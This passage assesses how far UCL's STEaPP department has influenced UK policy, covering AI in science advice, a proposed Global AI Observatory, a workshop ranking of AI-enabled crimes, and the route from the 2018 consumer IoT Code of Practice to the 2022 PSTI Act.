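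Tyler used to plan select committee inquiries in Parliament, which took him a great deal of time. In the Copyright Clearance Center podcast *Government Policy, Science Research, and Machine Authors* (2024), he said that ChatGPT would have been "fantastic" for this. He expected such tools to speed up the "donkey work" of science advice.

The case for using such a tool is strongest where an adviser can check the result. Someone who knows a field will notice if a draft brief misstates a well-known study. Advisers are much less likely to notice that a summary has left out an important study they have never read, and they often have to work outside their own field at short notice. An adviser who uses the tool to save a week of reading may not learn enough about the subject to question the result.

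Language models have improved greatly since 2023, so Tyler's comment is now more useful for its choice of tasks than as a guide to what the tools can do. A discussion paper by the Australian Academy of Science cites it alongside a 2024 evaluation of AI for science advice, which a separate group prepared for the UK's Government Office for Science. The evaluation shows official interest in the subject, but not that the comment prompted it.

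Mulgan's proposal was more ambitious. Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023), in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, argued that governments could not sensibly regulate what they did not understand. Their model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments and leaves policy to them. The observatory would have six jobs:

- keep a worldwide database of incidents involving AI, in a standard format
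- keep a register of the AI systems with the largest social and economic effects
- collect basic facts about AI, such as spending, location and uses
- run working groups on its effects in areas such as jobs, education and health care
- offer governments model laws that they could adapt
- publish an annual report, with forecasts for the next two or three years

The comparison with climate change is useful but incomplete. Climate scientists publish most of their evidence, so the climate panel's main task is to assess it. Much of the important information about AI belongs to companies that keep it secret, as Mulgan and colleagues acknowledged. They suggested rules on access to models and rewards for whistleblowers, but an observatory could not enforce either without governments' help. Developers would also have less reason to report an incident the more they had to hide. The climate panel is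 also slow, and its AI counterpart would have to assess new developments much faster while keeping the support of rival countries.

Mulgan returned to the subject in an article for the magazine Noema with Divya Siddarth, who also co-wrote the proposal. They described governments as trying desperately to catch up after years of neglect.

International bodies have since taken on some of the work the observatory was meant to do. In January 2025 an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the first International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel on AI that would publish regular assessments. Both bodies mainly summarise evidence, and neither is responsible for running the proposed register of AI systems. It is unclear whether Mulgan and his co-authors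 influenced either body, because many people had called for an AI version of the climate panel.

Of these projects, the observatory comes closest to addressing the safety of the most capable AI models. Mulgan and colleagues wanted it to track new abilities as they appeared and to record cases in which AI helped someone create a dangerous pathogen. They warned about "out-of-control AI" but also complained that "wild claims of existential risk" had distracted politicians and the media. Their proposal aimed to give governments better information. It does not include tests of whether an advanced model is safe or technical methods for keeping one under control, and neither does the department's work on medical devices, advertising and science advice.

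## How far the work has reached policy

A proposal like Mulgan's has no effect unless someone in government takes it up. STEaPP employs people to make that more likely, and its academics advise officials, sit on committees and brief politicians. This can bring research to the attention of policymakers, but the only way to tell whether it changes their decisions is to follow a particular policy from its first draft to the final rule.

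### Routes into government

STEaPP set up its Policy Impact Unit in 2018 to help policymakers make more use of UCL Engineering's research, according to *Senior Policy Manager*, an undated UCL job advertisement. The unit's staff find out what officials are working on, help researchers decide whom to approach, organise meetings and train academics to deal with policymakers. One adviser, Florence Greatrix, worked with engineering teams on subjects such as cyber security and the circular economy, according to *Florence Greatrix*, a profile from the Centre for Science and Policy.

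The unit also helped to write policy briefs on cryptocurrencies, counterfeit goods and crimes that AI makes possible. The research on AI came from the Dawes Centre for Future Crime, part of the neighbouring Security and Crime Science department. In February 2019, 31 people attended a two-day workshop there. Fourteen were academics, and the others included people from companies, the police and government. Participants ranked 20 possible crimes by how much each worried them.

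Greatrix (2020) presented the results in *AI enabled future crime*, on the website of the Police Foundation, a think tank. Fake audio and video ranked highest. A criminal might, for example, imitate a child on a video call and ask a relative for money. The group also worried about driverless vehicles used as weapons, phishing messages tailored to each victim, attacks on systems that AI controls, large-scale blackmail and fake news written by AI. It ranked AI-assisted stalking lower because participants thought it could not operate at scale, though they accepted that it could do extreme damage to a victim. A ranking that gives so much weight to scale will tend to pass over the abuse that Tanczer studies, in which one person targets another.

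Greatrix acknowledged that the results were speculative and reflected the participants' opinions. The brief gave police and officials an early, readable list of threats. UCL reported that the unit had helped to produce it, but did not report that anyone had acted on it.

It is unclear whether the unit was still operating in 2026. The job advertisement offered a permanent post and named Jennifer Reed as head of the unit. Day (2025) wrote in *How UCL Engineering is leading in research, industry and policy* that STEaPP was connecting engineering research with public policy, but did not mention the unit.

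Secondments seem to have played a small part. The only secondment in UCL's 2021 submission brought a researcher from the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime to an institute in Security and Crime Science. Julius Mugwagwa of STEaPP held a fellowship from the Economic and Social Research Council, a public funder, but used it to study health financing in South Africa and Zimbabwe. The department gained most of its inside knowledge of government by hiring people who had worked in it, such as Collins, Tyler and Mulgan.

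Committee seats are more common. UCL listed these among others:

| Member of STEaPP | Advisory role |
|---|---|
| Joanna Chataway | Board overseeing the UK government's Areas of Research Interest, the questions on which departments want research |
| Irina Brass | BSI's committee on standards policy and strategy |
| Geoff Mulgan | International advisory board on science and technology for the European Parliament |
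| Chris Tyler | Advisory council for the science and technology team at the US Government Accountability Office |
| Yacob Mulugetta | Scientific advisory group for the UN Secretary-General's climate envoy |

Some of STEaPP's work for governments is more direct. Steenmans led two projects for the United Arab Emirates, one to develop a national science policy strategy. Research centres run by Carr and Johnson held workshops every two or three months on how people might misuse new technologies. About 300 people from industry, charities, universities, government and the police took part in such events after 2017.

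In Parliament, Tanczer's work on connected devices and domestic abuse attracted the most attention. University College London credits her project with prompting a question from the MP Darren Jones and five written questions from Lord Fox and Lord Clement-Jones. But the peers asked about data ownership and portability, which Tanczer had studied with master's students in related research, so their questions are poor evidence that Parliament had become more concerned about abuse. Two briefings from the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology cited five of her publications. The office's staff write these briefings by reviewing research, so the citations show that staff found her work relevant but don't show that MPs acted on it.

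Tanczer's influence on support services is probably more important, because support workers can use guidance and training with the next person who asks for help, whereas a parliamentary question may lead nowhere. She trained staff at several charities and at Hackney Council's domestic abuse service. According to University College London, the NCSC also based guidance on technology-facilitated abuse on her work, but the public version of the case study omits part of the evidence for this, so it is hard to tell how much of the guidance came from her research.

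### Research on how governments use advice

Some STEaPP staff study these routes as well as using them. Tyler's main practical achievement was an ESRC-funded social science section in the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology. UCL lists the section among the department's research projects, but it probably resulted more from Tyler's years running the office than from his work at STEaPP.

UCL wrote that the section had changed how Parliament uses evidence, but did not explain what had changed or how anyone had measured it. Researchers could test the claim by comparing select committee reports from before and after the section opened, to see whether committees used more social science and whether it altered their recommendations. Other causes would still be hard to rule out, since committees also change their members, staff and subjects.

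At STEaPP, Tyler has brought together people from high-, middle- and low-income countries to explore research questions about scientific advice to legislatures. Unlike a minister's adviser, who serves one person with a decision to make, a parliamentary adviser serves members of rival parties, who may use the same briefing to argue for opposite policies. Legislatures in poorer countries may also have far fewer staff to find and check research. Asking people from many countries is a good way to find out which questions matter to them, but answering those questions would require studying what legislators do with the advice they get.

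Chataway led the International Public Policy Observatory, another ESRC project. Its researchers combined existing knowledge about the social effects of COVID-19, on subjects such as homelessness, housing, care and mental health, to help governments make better decisions. Such synthesis suits officials who cannot wait years for a new study, but it depends on existing studies, and early in a pandemic there are few good ones. UCL's 2021 account describes the observatory's aims but not its findings, so it doesn't show whether the work improved any decision.

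### From the Code of Practice to the law

The security of consumer devices is a better test of influence, because STEaPP's staff were involved early and the government published documents along the way. In December 2016 the government began reviewing the subject with the NCSC, to protect people in their homes and prevent a repeat of that year's attacks made through poorly secured devices.

The review led to the Code of Practice. The UK government published a draft on 7 March 2018 in its *Secure by Design* report, then held an informal consultation. The final version followed on 14 October, according to DCMS's *Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security* (2018), so some sources date the Code to March and others to October.

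The Code set out thirteen voluntary guidelines in order of importance. The first three asked companies to stop using default passwords, to give security researchers a public contact for reporting flaws, and to keep software updated. The third also asked them to publish the minimum period for which a device would receive updates. The government hoped the market would solve the problem but warned in the draft that it would make the guidelines compulsory if the market did not.

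In February 2019, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published a technical specification, TS 103 645, based on the Code. It then began turning the specification into a European standard, EN 303 645, and released a draft that November. Manufacturers in other countries could therefore follow a standard based on the British guidelines.

In May 2019 the government consulted on legislation. Its preferred option was to require a security label on every connected product on sale. A product that failed the first three guidelines would carry a negative label, but shops could still sell it. Several of the 60 formal responses criticised this idea. Some respondents thought it left too much of the burden on consumers, and others pointed out that a printed label would go out of date when someone discovered a new flaw.

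In its *Government response to the "Regulatory proposals for consumer Internet of Things (IoT) security" consultation* (2020), DCMS shelved plans for a voluntary label and confirmed the three requirements as the starting point for a law. The department then compared three options in its impact assessment, *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2021). The figures below are its estimates of net benefit over ten years, in 2019 prices.

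| Option | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary label | £3.7 million | –£28.4 million to £140.1 million |
| Compulsory label, positive or negative | £1.06 billion | –£446 million to £6.4 billion |
| Minimum security requirements | £6.8 billion | £379 million to £16.4 billion |

The ranges are wide because officials had to guess at important numbers. For example, the central estimate for minimum requirements assumes that these requirements would halve cyber crime incidents. The ranking of the options is more convincing than the amounts, since a law that keeps insecure products out of the shops does not depend on shoppers reading a label.

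Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in 2022. Regulations under the Act took effect on 29 April 2024, according to DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT*. The three security duties match the Code's first three guidelines, except that the duty on updates only requires companies to state how long a product will receive them, as techUK's *The PSTI Act for Consumer IOT* explains.

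### How much UCL contributed

UCL's researchers had access to the officials who wrote these rules. Carr, Brass and Tanczer sat on the expert advisory group for the review. The UK government wrote in the draft report that it had "drawn extensively" on PETRAS's resources. It also published a PETRAS review that DCMS had commissioned, *Summary literature review of industry recommendations and international developments on IoT security*, by Tanczer, Blythe and colleagues.

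For this review, the researchers read reports from industry in the summer of 2017 and from eleven international organisations that autumn. They listed the security measures that at least two reports recommended, and all three of the later legal duties are on the list. The law did not necessarily come from the review, because the researchers were collecting published advice that officials could have found themselves. The list may still have helped officials see which measures had wide support.

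The review gives even less reason to credit UCL with the decision to legislate. Tanczer and colleagues reported that industry wanted to regulate itself, while independent experts such as the security specialist Bruce Schneier often preferred binding rules. In their recommendations, they said the UK was well placed to lead internationally because of its experience with "market-driven, self-regulatory approaches". The government later decided that the voluntary approach had failed.

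Other people also had a strong claim to influence. David Rogers, who runs the security company Copper Horse, wrote the draft Code in collaboration with DCMS, according to his post *A Code of Practice for Security in Consumer IoT Products and Services* (2018). Land Mobile's *An MBE for Copper Horse's CEO* (2019) also names him as the Code's author. Rogers thought there was "nothing truly ground-breaking" in it, since mobile phone makers had solved many of the same problems years earlier. He and his colleagues discussed at length which guidelines to put first and chose the three they expected to improve security most.

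The NCSC gave similar reasons for making those three compulsory, according to presentation slides from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The IoT Security Foundation (2018), an industry body, was also on the advisory group, and DCMS consulted more than 100 interested parties during the review. The three STEaPP academics' membership of the group does not by itself show whether they made important points in its meetings.

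UCL's boldest claim of policy influence is about a different department, Security and Crime Science. In its REF case study, UCL wrote that research by Shane Johnson's team there had "a fundamental impact" on the policy that the government was developing. PETRAS funded part of this research, so STEaPP can take some credit for supporting it, but not for the findings.

The public version omits the text immediately after the claim and one of the supporting documents. The remaining example is from Canada, where a group that included the government and the Internet Society discussed the team's publications at length in its reports. The missing text may contain good evidence, such as a statement from a British official, but without it readers have to rely on UCL's own statement.

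It is difficult to tell how far Johnson's study of 270 devices influenced the law. In the material his team examined, no manufacturer stated how long it would provide security updates, which the law now requires. But the requirement was already in the draft Code in March 2018, and the team published its study in 2019, so the study is unlikely to have been the origin of the idea. The researchers may have shown officials early results, or the study may have strengthened the case for making the guideline compulsory.

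Johnson's team also used large survey experiments to show that people of different ages and backgrounds care about the security of connected devices and will pay for it. In 2018 the government wrote that consumers were not putting security ahead of other features. By 2020 DCMS described security as an important consideration for them, which is closer to Johnson's view, but it cited a separate survey of 6,482 consumers, who ranked security third among the things they wanted to know about a product.

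The researchers worked most directly on labels, but the government eventually chose another policy. It had planned to develop its label with a PETRAS project and published PETRAS IoT Hub's *Rapid evidence assessment on labelling schemes for IoT security*. When DCMS estimated how many shoppers would switch to a product with a good label, it relied on research about food labels, although Johnson's team had published an experiment on labels for connected devices the year before. Officials may have found the food research through the PETRAS review. If so, UCL influenced the calculation, but not in the way its case study suggests.

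STEaPP's most distinctive finding, that abusers can control a device through their own accounts, is also not covered by the three duties. The 2021 report on this problem for DCMS came partly from the Building Evidence for CoP Legislation project, according to PETRAS. By then, officials had already chosen the three duties. DCMS has said it intends to add more over time, so the finding could still affect later rules.

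On this evidence, STEaPP's staff, along with many other people, helped to inform the Code, and officials valued them enough to keep commissioning work. But the main reasons for the law seem to be the attacks of 2016, the technical advice of Rogers and the NCSC, and the failure of too many manufacturers to follow voluntary guidelines. Day went further in 2025, writing that PETRAS had shaped national strategies and industry practice, but gave no example. In the same article, which drew on an interview with the engineering faculty's vice-dean for enterprise, Day reported that the faculty wanted to measure its impact better.

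The department's influence on UK AI policy in 2025 and 2026 is uncertain. Influence is most plausible in medical devices, because the medicines regulator was a partner in Brass's project and the government has since accepted proposals much like the staged licensing discussed at STEaPP in 2016. But the European Medicines Agency was already trying that approach, so British officials could have learned of it from many places. Better evidence would be a citation in the national commission's working papers, or an official's account of how the research changed a proposal.
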